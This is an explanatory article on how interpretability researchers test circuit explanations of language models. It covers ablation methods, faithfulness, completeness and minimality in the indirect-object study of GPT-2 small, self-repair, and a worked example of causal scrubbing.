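# Testing whether a circuit explains a language model's behavior: faithfulness, completeness, minimality and causal scrubbing

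## What a circuit claim says and how ablation tests it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training sets a language model's numerical weights, but nobody writes the procedure the model follows, so researchers have to recover it from the weights and from the numbers the model computes as it runs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning compiled software back into readable source code. The result is often a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that the researchers claim produces one particular behavior. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and checking the proposal. The checking is hard, and it depends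 on how language models are built.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. Most circuit research on language models concerns the transformer, the dominant design. A transformer first converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding. The vectors pass through a series of layers, which contain two kinds of component.

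Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head copies to the current position. The weights the head gives to each position make up its attention pattern, which researchers can plot. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

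Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components take as their input. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the total into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

The residual stream is the sum of the embedding and all earlier components' outputs, so any component can use the output of any earlier one. It is therefore natural to draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the embeddings, heads, MLP layers and logits, with an edge from each node to every later node that takes in its output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behavior. To run the circuit by itself, they replace only the outputs of nodes outside it with something uninformative, then look at the resulting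 logits.

### The standard account of induction

The best-known circuit handles repeated text. Suppose a passage begins with "Mr. Dursley was the director of a firm called Grunnings" and some sentences later reaches "Mrs. Durs". *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* works through this passage with a model that splits "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". A good prediction for the next token is therefore "ley", even if the name never appeared in the model's training data.

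Elhage and colleagues explained how a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers could manage this.

1. At the position of the first "ley", a previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back and adds a vector to the residual stream that amounts to "the token before this one was *urs*".
2. At the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer forms its query from the current token. The key at "ley" now carries the mark left in step 1, so the two match. The head attends to "ley", copies it, and so raises the logit of "ley" as the next token.

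Researchers write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. One layer can't implement it because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, B and the second A share no information for a head to match on until the first step has happened.

Written as a circuit, the account requires the previous-token head to affect the induction head only through its key. The induction head's query and value should come directly from the token embeddings, and the other first-layer heads should not affect it for this behavior.

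### Why a good story isn't enough

The account is plausible, and the attention patterns seem to fit it. The Dursley post studies a model with two layers of eight heads and picks its previous-token head by eye from plots of the first layer. That head mostly attends to the previous token, but it sometimes attends to the current token, and on some words it puts substantial attention on the marker at the start of the text. The plots don't show whether these exceptions are noise or part of how the head works.

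An attention pattern shows where a head takes information from, but not what the information is or whether any later component uses it. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads often attend to a default token when they find no match, and that the value vector there tends to be small, so a head can attend strongly to a token and move almost nothing from it. They also note that the induction head's own pattern doesn't show that it depends on the previous-token head. Other diagrams can mislead too. One in their paper appeared to show the induction heads drawing on a single first-layer head, as the simple account predicts, but that result later turned out to come from a software bug. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

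Observing a head's behavior also doesn't establish its mechanism. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token last time and makes that token more likely. The paper uses this behavioral definition because tracing the weights becomes much harder in large models. But a head could meet the definition through a mechanism other than the two steps above.

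### Three ways to remove a component

Researchers can learn more by intervening on the model. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes the usual approach as "ablate, then measure". Ablating a component means replacing its activation (the numbers it outputs on a given run) so that it no longer carries information about the current input. Performance should drop if the component matters and otherwise stay the same.

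*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports a case where attention plots and ablation agree. It studies masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens using the text on both sides. The researchers labeled first-layer heads by whether they attend to the token left or right of the blank, then ablated heads one at a time by replacing their outputs with averages. In the run shown in detail, ablating either the labeled left-hand or right-hand head lowered the model's induction score far more than ablating any other head.

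There are three common choices for the replacement value. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference dataset, and resample ablation uses the component's activation on another input.

These can disagree badly, as some invented arithmetic shows. Let two heads output the numbers *a* and *b*. On half of all inputs both output 1, and on the other half both output 3. A later component compares them, and the model's score is 6 − (*a* − *b*)². The intact model scores 6 every time, since *a* and *b* always agree. Now ablate the first head:

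| Replacement for *a* | Score when *b* = 1 | Score when *b* = 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Zero | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| Mean, which is 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Resample, 1 or 3 with equal chance | 6 or 2 | 2 or 6 | 4 |

Zero ablation makes the head look vital, mean ablation makes it look almost dispensable, and resampling gives a result in between. The head never outputs 0, and the comparison goes badly wrong when given that value. The head never outputs the mean, 2, either, but the comparison happens to work almost as well with it. Resampling uses only values that the head produces, but it picks the wrong one half the time.

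The ablation methods also give different results when a component's output is the same on every input. Mean and resample ablation then change nothing, while zero ablation may severely impair the model. Wang and colleagues object to zero ablation partly because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a component's average output as a fixed offset. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results in practice. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that circuits needed more components to keep performing well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

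Mean and resample ablation remove what varies across a dataset and keep what stays constant. If a head outputs a person's name in every sentence of the dataset, mean ablation removes the information about which name it is but keeps the information that it is a name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example from a tiny transformer that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation shows that the model needs this edge, and resample ablation shows that it doesn't. Both results are correct, because zero ablation tests whether the model needs the edge's output at all, while resample ablation tests whether it needs the part that varies across the dataset. The choice of ablation and dataset therefore determines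 what the experiment tests.

### Nodes, edges and paths

Researchers also have to choose how much of the graph to ablate at once. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one component receives from that node. Ablating a path changes the signal along one chain of connections from input to output.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the difference with a network of two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, each of which adds its output to a running total. On input *x* the network computes

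*f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*.

The input appears four times, once for each path through the network. Labeling the copies separately gives

*f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀.

Resampling the node *f*₀ means feeding another input to both *x*₁ and *x*₃. If the hypothesis is only that *f*₁ doesn't use the output of *f*₀, the right test changes *x*₃ and leaves the other three copies alone. In a network this small, ablating the edge from *f*₀ to *f*₁ does that. With a third layer, the output of *f*₁ would go both to *f*₂ and straight to the final sum, so ablating the edge would disturb both routes, while ablating a path would disturb only one. Testing individual paths takes a lot of computation, since each extra layer in this design doubles the number of paths. Miller and colleagues left path-level experiments out of their study for that reason.

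The difference between ablating a node and ablating an edge matters for induction. The standard account concerns one edge, from the previous-token head to the induction head's key. Ablating the whole previous-token head also disturbs its direct effect on the logits and every other later head that uses its output, so a drop in performance could come from those paths instead.

### Logit difference and percentage recovered

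Most of these experiments measure how well the model still performs, often by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a specific wrong answer. Wang and colleagues used it on sentences that name two people and then have one give something to the other. If Mary and John visit a store and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary" and the wrong answer is "John". GPT-2 small's average logit difference across 100,000 such sentences was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

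Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the alternatives when measures disagree. Components add to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logit difference roughly add up too, which isn't true of probabilities. A component that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally also doesn't change the difference, which is useful for studying how the model picks between them. They warn, however, that the measure can give a false positive. If a damaged model strongly favors the wrong answer, further damage that flattens its predictions will improve the logit difference without restoring any ability.

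To score a circuit, researchers usually divide its logit difference by the full model's:

percentage recovered = (circuit's logit difference ÷ full model's logit difference) × 100.

If the full model scores 3.56 on a sentence and the circuit, with everything outside it ablated, scores 2.67, the circuit recovers 2.67 ÷ 3.56, or 75%, of the model's score. A circuit that scores 4.45 recovers 125%, so it gives the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model does. A circuit that scores −0.89 recovers −25% and ranks the wrong name higher. A match is 100%, so a circuit that recovers 125% fails to match the model just as one that recovers 75% does.

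On this scale, 0% means no preference between the two names. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead set 0% at the result of swapping the entire input for another one. If that swap left a logit difference of 0.5, the same circuit, with its logit difference of 2.67, would recover 2.17 of a possible 3.06, or 71%. Their measure also takes the size of the error on each input before averaging, so an overshoot on one sentence can't cancel a shortfall on another.

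### Enough parts, and the right description of them

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit's parts suffice for the behavior. Removing one part at a time tests whether the model needs that part when the others are intact. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. In an AND gate, the output needs both A and B, so removing either one breaks it. In an OR gate, A or B alone is enough, so removing just one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time may wrongly dismiss both. Real models contain parts that back each other up in this way. The sufficiency test can miss them too, because a circuit that includes only A would pass even though the full model can also use B.

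A set of parts may be enough to produce the behavior and still be described incorrectly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state that localization, finding which parts matter, does not consider what those parts compute. The Dursley post makes the same point about induction. An experiment can show that the induction head relies on one particular first-layer head for its keys without showing that this first-layer head passes on information about the previous token. When researchers leave that head intact, its output is unchanged, and their label for it does not affect the result.

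Testing the label requires a more selective swap. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. To check what the head contributes, a researcher can replace its signal to the neuron with the signal from a prompt that keeps "Nobel" but replaces "Peace" with a random word. The neuron's direct input from "Peace" can come from a prompt that keeps "Peace" but replaces "Nobel" with a random word. If each route carries only the word that the hypothesis assigns to it, the model still answers "Prize". If the head was passing along something about "Peace", the model should be less likely to answer "Prize". A test that left the head intact would not reveal this.

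## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality in the indirect-object study

The sentences about Mary and John come from a task that Wang and colleagues call indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary, the right answer, is the indirect object. The researchers wrote 15 templates, put the two names in either order, and filled in names, places and objects at random. GPT-2 small gave the receiver's name a higher logit than the subject's in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, though the receiver's name had an average probability of only 49%.The researchers proposed that the model does the equivalent of three steps:

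1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They claimed that a circuit of 26 attention heads carries out these steps and devised three criteria to test this claim. The circuit did well on the easier tests but failed the hardest one.

### How the circuit works

To find the heads, the researchers worked backward from the logits. They paired each sentence with one that had the same wording but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". Nothing in the second sentence singles out one name as the receiver. They then ran the model on the first sentence, but replaced one head's direct input to the logits with its input from the second sentence. A sharp drop in the logit difference meant that this direct connection mattered. Next they looked for the heads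 that influenced those heads, and repeated the process back toward the input.

Three late heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero), raised the right name's logit the most. The researchers called them name movers. From the last position, these heads attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name to the output. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended to a single name. That name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. The researchers speculated that these negative name movers help the model hedge, which would lower its loss when it is wrong.

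Four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers away from "John". These S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend from the last position to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries. They could be passing on which name to avoid, or which position. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences:

| Information about the name | Original position information | Reversed position information |
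|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The numbers are average logit differences, and 3.55 is the unaltered model's score on this sample. Position and name both affect the score, but reversing the position alone is enough to make the model favor "John". The researchers found that 2.31*p* + 0.99*t* fits the six results with an average error of 7% of the baseline. Here *p* is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and *t* is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, unrelated or reversed name.

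The position information originates at the second "John". Duplicate token heads there attend directly to the first "John". Induction heads find it indirectly. Previous-token heads mark "went" as the token after "John", and the induction heads then attend to "went". In the standard account of induction, an induction head would then predict "went", but here the S-inhibition heads use its output as a pointer to the first "John". The researchers did not establish how the induction heads produce this pointer, and for lack of time they omitted some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads.

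| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark "went" as the token after "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same thing through the mark on "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
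| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over copying if the name movers are missing |

Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 fit their class labels more loosely because their attention patterns are blurrier than those of the other heads in their classes. The researchers called them "fuzzy". The number of heads also differs between versions of the study. Wang and colleagues include 26 heads in the full list in the 2022 version, but give 28 heads in seven classes in the abstract published with the 2023 ICLR paper.

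### Running the circuit by itself

A node in this study is one head at one token position, so the circuit includes its heads only at the positions where they contribute to the task. The circuit contains 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs. To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the other pairs, replacing their activations with averages from the sentences with three unrelated names.

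They did not average over the ordinary sentences, because every ordinary sentence repeats a name. A head's average output could therefore still carry the information that a repetition had occurred, and detecting that repetition is part of what the circuit is supposed to do. They also averaged over each template separately, because a given position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. A single average across templates would have obscured information about grammar as well as names.

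The study left all the MLP layers intact. Ablating the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the full model's logit difference, and ablating all the later ones together reduced it to −1.1. So the circuit's scores measure 26 heads working with every MLP layer in the model, and the study explains little of what those layers contribute.

### The three criteria

Let *F* stand for the average logit difference, *M* for the full model and *C* for the circuit with every head outside it ablated. The first criterion is faithfulness, which requires this gap to be small:

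|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|.

Since *F* is an average over sentences, overshoots and shortfalls can cancel out here.

A circuit can also be faithful while leaving out redundant parts. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical circuits, *C*₁ and *C*₂, joined by an OR operation. Suppose the model scores 4 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. A researcher who has found only *C*₁ will measure a score of 4 for both the circuit and the model, and won't be able to tell from this comparison that *C*₂ exists.

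Completeness addresses this by removing the same nodes from the circuit and the model. For every subset *K* of the circuit, the incompleteness score should be small:

|*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)|.

The backslash means "with these nodes ablated as well". If *K* is empty, the formula gives the faithfulness gap again, so a complete circuit must also be faithful. In the OR example, the telling choice is to remove *C*₁ itself:

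| Proposed circuit | Nodes removed (*K*) | Circuit's score | Model's score | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C*₁ | None | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| *C*₁ | *C*₁ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| *C*₁ and *C*₂ | *C*₁ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| *C*₁ and *C*₂ | *C*₁ and *C*₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher could make any circuit complete by including the entire model. Minimality guards against that. For every node *v* in the circuit there should be some set *K* of other circuit nodes that makes this score large:

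|*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)|.

The formula measures the effect of removing *v* after the nodes in *K* have been removed. If the circuit consists of *C*₁ and *C*₂, and *v* is an essential node of *C*₁, removing *v* alone changes nothing because *C*₂ still works. With *K* = *C*₂, removing *v* lowers the score from 4 to 0, so *v* has a minimality score of 4 and belongs in the circuit. An idle node would have a minimality score of 0 for every *K*.

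### The circuit's scores

The circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.46 against a full-model logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's score under mean ablation with the three-name averages. That gap implies a circuit score of 3.10, but the minimality results in the study's appendix start from 2.62, which would mean the circuit recovered only 74%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

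Completeness takes much more computation to test. Even if each head counts as a single unit, 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and each needs its own average over many sentences. The researchers chose *K* in three ways: they drew sets at random, removed whole classes such as all the name movers, and ran a greedy search for sets on which the circuit would score badly. Starting with an empty *K*, the search repeatedly drew ten of the circuit's remaining nodes at random and added the one that made the most difference.

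Random sets and whole classes gave small incompleteness scores, but the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. (This figure is unrelated to the 87% for faithfulness and, unlike it, should be low.) The criterion applies to every subset, so the circuit is incomplete by the researchers' own definition. They couldn't tell what was missing because the sets mixed heads from different classes. One set consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head.

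For comparison, they built a naive 13-head circuit, half the size of the full one, with no backup or negative name movers and only two heads each from the induction and duplicate token classes. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it matched the model's average logit difference better than the full circuit did. This may be partly because its omissions cancel out, since leaving out the negative heads raises the logit difference and leaving out the backup heads lowers it. When they removed random sets of heads or whole classes, the model kept far more of its performance than the naive circuit did, which showed that the circuit was incomplete. Those two tests can therefore detect missing heads, so the full circuit's good results on them are evidence of its completeness. But the greedy search, the hardest test, found similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits, so the full circuit's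 13 extra heads gave no clear advantage there.

All 26 heads passed the minimality test, if a change of 1% of the full model's logit difference counts as passing. The researchers chose a different *K* for different heads, as these examples from their appendix show:

| Head tested (*v*) | Heads already removed (*K*) | Score before removing *v* | Score after | Change as % of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
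| 0.1, duplicate token | The other two duplicate token heads | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 10.7, negative name mover | The other negative name mover | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| 5.8, induction | Both negative name movers | 4.07 | 3.83 | 7% |
| 9.6, name mover | The other two name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 9.0, backup name mover | Name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

The formula ignores the direction of the change, so a head can pass by making the circuit worse. That is appropriate for head 10.7, which is supposed to lower the right name's logit, but odd for head 9.6. With the other two name movers gone, removing 9.6 slightly raised the logit difference, although its label implies that removing it should lower the difference.

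The criterion is also fairly easy to meet, because a head needs only one favorable *K* and the researchers were free to search for it. They set no threshold in advance. For the weakest backup heads, a change of 0.04 in the logit difference is weak evidence that the head belongs in the circuit, and the researchers acknowledge that some heads contribute very little.

### Using the algorithm to fool the model

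If the model finds the receiver by discarding repeated names, repeating the receiver's name should disrupt its prediction. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives her something. As a control, they used the same templates with the subject's name in the extra sentence.

| Prompts | Average logit difference | Average probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
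|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence repeats the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence repeats the receiver | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence alone doesn't cause the errors. The experiment is useful evidence because the researchers changed only the prompt, without ablating any part of the model, and the model went wrong in the way their account suggested.

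The result also shows that the three steps don't fully explain the model's behavior. If the model followed only those steps, it would discard both names in these prompts and have nothing left to output. Yet it preferred the right name more than three-quarters of the time. The researchers saw that the S-inhibition heads now attended to both the second "John" and the second "Mary", but they did not work out how the model usually still recovers the answer. They also concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing about the circuit.

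### Backup heads and self-repair

The researchers found the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed any copies of the name movers. They ablated all three name movers at once, expecting the behavior to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had changed what they did. Some heads that had barely affected the logits now raised the correct name's logit. The negative name movers lowered it less, and head 10.7 even began to raise it.

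The researchers labeled as backups the eight heads that had a direct effect above 2% and were not already in another class. They describe this choice as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favors the first "John", and one attends to the second.

Researchers usually call this compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that the network learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that had been trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for self-repair, though it might strengthen the effect in models trained with it.

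McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researchers resample-ablate the layer and let the change affect later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation can also disrupt whatever depends on the layer.

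After the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one often compensated by contributing more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally push down the model's top answer, also compensated by pushing it down less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn that a small drop after ablation is weak evidence that a component is unimportant, and that the network may best withstand the loss of its more important components.

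Some self-repair doesn't require backup components. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied negative head 10.7 on general web text. If earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components may predict "love" again, and suppressing it helps the model predict "war". To measure how much of the head's behavior this explains, the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression and compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from mean-ablating the head's entire direct effect. Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the effect.

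This explains why the negative heads seem to repair the indirect-object circuit. They lower the logit for "Mary" in response to the name movers raising it. Ablating the name movers leaves less to suppress, so the negative heads stop subtracting and the logit difference partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after ablating the three name movers, then added up the changes. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads instead start copying the name themselves.

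These two studies looked at either whole layers or one narrow task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, resample-ablated single heads in several model families on text like their training data. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't show up in the final logit. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, in models ranging from GPT-2 small to one with 7 billion parameters. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the lost direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

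They estimate that perhaps 30% of this repair comes from layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes its logits. Removing a head's output tends to make the residual stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, of which the ablated head supplied 0.5. If the remaining 9.5 is scaled up by 2%, the logit becomes 9.69, and the apparent loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

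The type of ablation also affects this. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in a 160-million-parameter model on the tokens where its direct effect was greatest. The rescaling enlarged what remained on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

These findings make a failed completeness test harder to interpret. When researchers remove *K* from the full model, every other head can respond to the loss, but when they remove it from the circuit, the heads outside the circuit are fixed at their average outputs and can't respond. Any self-repair by outside heads will therefore appear as incompleteness, even if those heads do almost nothing when the model is intact. Rescaling could also affect the circuit and the full model differently because their residual streams differ, and in that case there would be no missing head to add.

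Whether a backup head belongs in the circuit depends on what the circuit is for. An explanation of how the intact model picks "Mary" can reasonably leave out a head that acts only after the name movers are gone, but a prediction of what happens when the name movers are disabled has to include it. The completeness criterion requires the circuit and the model to match after any removal, so the circuit must include backup heads and do more than explain the model's normal behavior.

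### AND, OR and additive connections

Self-repair is one way for a model to contain alternatives that single ablations miss. Components that always do the same job side by side are another. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits as combinations of three kinds of connection, which they call AND, OR and ADDER gates. AND and OR gates behave as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example, while an ADDER gate sums its inputs. They built each kind in a tiny transformer with two heads and zero-ablated the heads:

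| Heads left intact | AND output | OR output | ADDER output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one head from the intact model changes the AND and ADDER outputs but not the OR output. Restoring one head after both have been ablated changes the OR and ADDER outputs but not the AND output. Most methods for finding circuits work by removal, so they tend to miss OR inputs. If such a method deletes connections as it goes, it will delete the first OR input it tests, because the output stays the same, and keep the second, because removing that one too would change the output. Which input ends up in the circuit therefore depends on the order of the search.

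Chen and colleagues applied this reasoning to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They replaced activations with ones from a sentence with another name, such as "Alice", in place of the second "John". They ran an automated search once by removal and once by restoration. They classified connections found only by removal as AND, those found only by restoration as OR, and those found by both as ADDER.

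In the resulting graphs, AND gates mostly combined heads from different classes in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while OR gates almost always combined heads from the same class. For instance, several apparently interchangeable induction heads fed the same S-inhibition head. This fits the original finding that the circuit is highly redundant. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, the sorting puts some ADDER connections in the wrong group, so the researchers compared circuits of equal size.

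They also test completeness differently. They delete the whole circuit from the model, instead of sampling many sets *K*, and measure how much the model's output changes. A large change supports completeness because it means that nothing left in the model can do the task. In the example with two parallel circuits, deleting *C*₁ leaves the model's score at 4, which shows that *C*₁ is incomplete. This test is close to Wang and colleagues' test with *K* set to the entire circuit, so it avoids searching through millions of subsets.

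The shortcut can also pass an incomplete circuit. If a circuit contains only one input to an AND gate, deleting that input breaks the gate, so the circuit passes even though the other input is missing. The faithfulness test would catch this error, because one input can't produce the behavior alone, but it would not detect a missing second input to an OR gate, which the deletion test catches. Self-repair is a problem here as well, because the rest of the model can compensate when the entire circuit is deleted.

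Removing the circuits found by combining the two searches did more damage, on this task and two others, than removing circuits with the same number of connections found by the removal-only search. The combined circuits also varied less across random seeds. With one search method and circuits of 1,000 connections, they differed from each other by about 22 fewer connections, on average, than the removal-only circuits did. However, Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in faithfulness between the two kinds of circuit.

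## How causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis

The three criteria from the indirect-object study test whether a circuit contains the right heads, but not whether the researchers have labeled those heads correctly. Causal scrubbing tests both together. Researchers specify which parts of the model matter and what information each part carries. An algorithm then finds the activation swaps that should make no difference if this hypothesis is right, makes many of them in the same run, and measures how well the model still performs.

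Redwood Research compares the goal of causal scrubbing to automated software testing. Researchers had been designing new checks for each circuit, and judging a result took a deep understanding of both the explanation and the model. With a mechanical test, they could start from a rough hypothesis, make it more specific, and see how much performance the model loses at each step.

### Writing the hypothesis down

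The behavior to explain is the average of some function *f* over a dataset. Usually *f* runs the model on an input and computes its loss, a measure of how far the prediction is from the right answer. The dataset therefore has to include the right answers, or labels. A hypothesis has three parts:

- *G* is a graph of the model's computation. It must give the same result as *f* on every input in the dataset.
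- *I*, the interpretation, is a simpler graph whose nodes compute features that people can understand, such as whether a number is greater than 3.
- *c* maps each node of *I* to a different node of *G*. Wherever *I* has an edge, *G* must have one between the corresponding nodes.

Any node or edge of *G* with no counterpart in *I* is unimportant under the hypothesis.

The map pairs up nodes but doesn't specify how a component encodes its feature. Causal scrubbing therefore tests only whether a component's activations are interchangeable between inputs that share a feature value. For example, a head could output either a large or a small number for "greater than 3", and the test result would be the same.

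Researchers may redraw *G* in any way that leaves its results unchanged. If two later components use the same head for different purposes, researchers can draw the head twice and give each copy its own role. To test a claim about an exact quantity, they can split an activation into the value they predict and a remainder, then claim that only the predicted value matters. But *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) calls this freedom to redraw *G* one of the biggest theoretical problems with its approach. For example, if a model had zero loss on every input, a graph that always outputs zero would be a valid redrawing but would explain nothing about the model.

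### Which swaps the hypothesis permits

The researchers illustrate the method with a small network that takes in three numbers. Components A, B and C each receive all three, and D combines their outputs into an answer, True or False. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D answers True if at least one of them is. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number don't affect the answer.

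The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are both labeled True. Their first numbers are both greater than 3, so A's activation on one input should be able to replace its activation on the other. The same goes for D, since each input has at least one qualifying number. B's activations are not interchangeable, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't.

The hypothesis also permits unrestricted swaps of anything it treats as unimportant. C's activation can come from any input, and so can the second and third numbers that go into A and the first and third that go into B. Resample-ablating everything outside a circuit uses only these unrestricted swaps, so it doesn't test the labels. Testing the labels requires swaps between inputs that share a feature value.

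### One scrubbed run

The algorithm starts at the output and works back toward the input. At each component it finds the inputs whose activations could stand in for the current one, picks one at random, and then does the same for whatever feeds that component. Here is one complete run, with invented numbers apart from the researchers' own two inputs:

1. Draw a reference input, (5, 6, 7), labeled True. The loss will compare the final answer with this label.
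2. For D, draw an input that also has at least one of its first two numbers above 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. On (8, 0, 4), the first number is above 3 and the second isn't. For A, draw an input whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 1, 9). For B, draw one whose second number isn't, such as (2, 3, 6). For C, draw any input, such as (1, 7, 2).
4. A should need only its first number, so keep the 4 and take the other two numbers from a random input, such as (0, 9, 5). A now runs on (4, 9, 5).
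5. B should need only its second number, so keep the 3 and take the others from another random input, such as (7, 2, 8). B now runs on (7, 3, 8).
6. Run C on (1, 7, 2), pass all three outputs to D, and compute the loss.

If the hypothesis is right, A's output means "yes", B's means "no", and D answers True, so the loss stays as low as it was before the swaps. Now suppose that A actually checks whether the first number is greater than 5. The intact model still gets (5, 6, 7) right, because B detects the 6. In the scrubbed run, A receives a 4 and B a 3, so D answers False and the loss rises sharply. Over many runs, such failures raise the average loss, which shows that the label on A is wrong.

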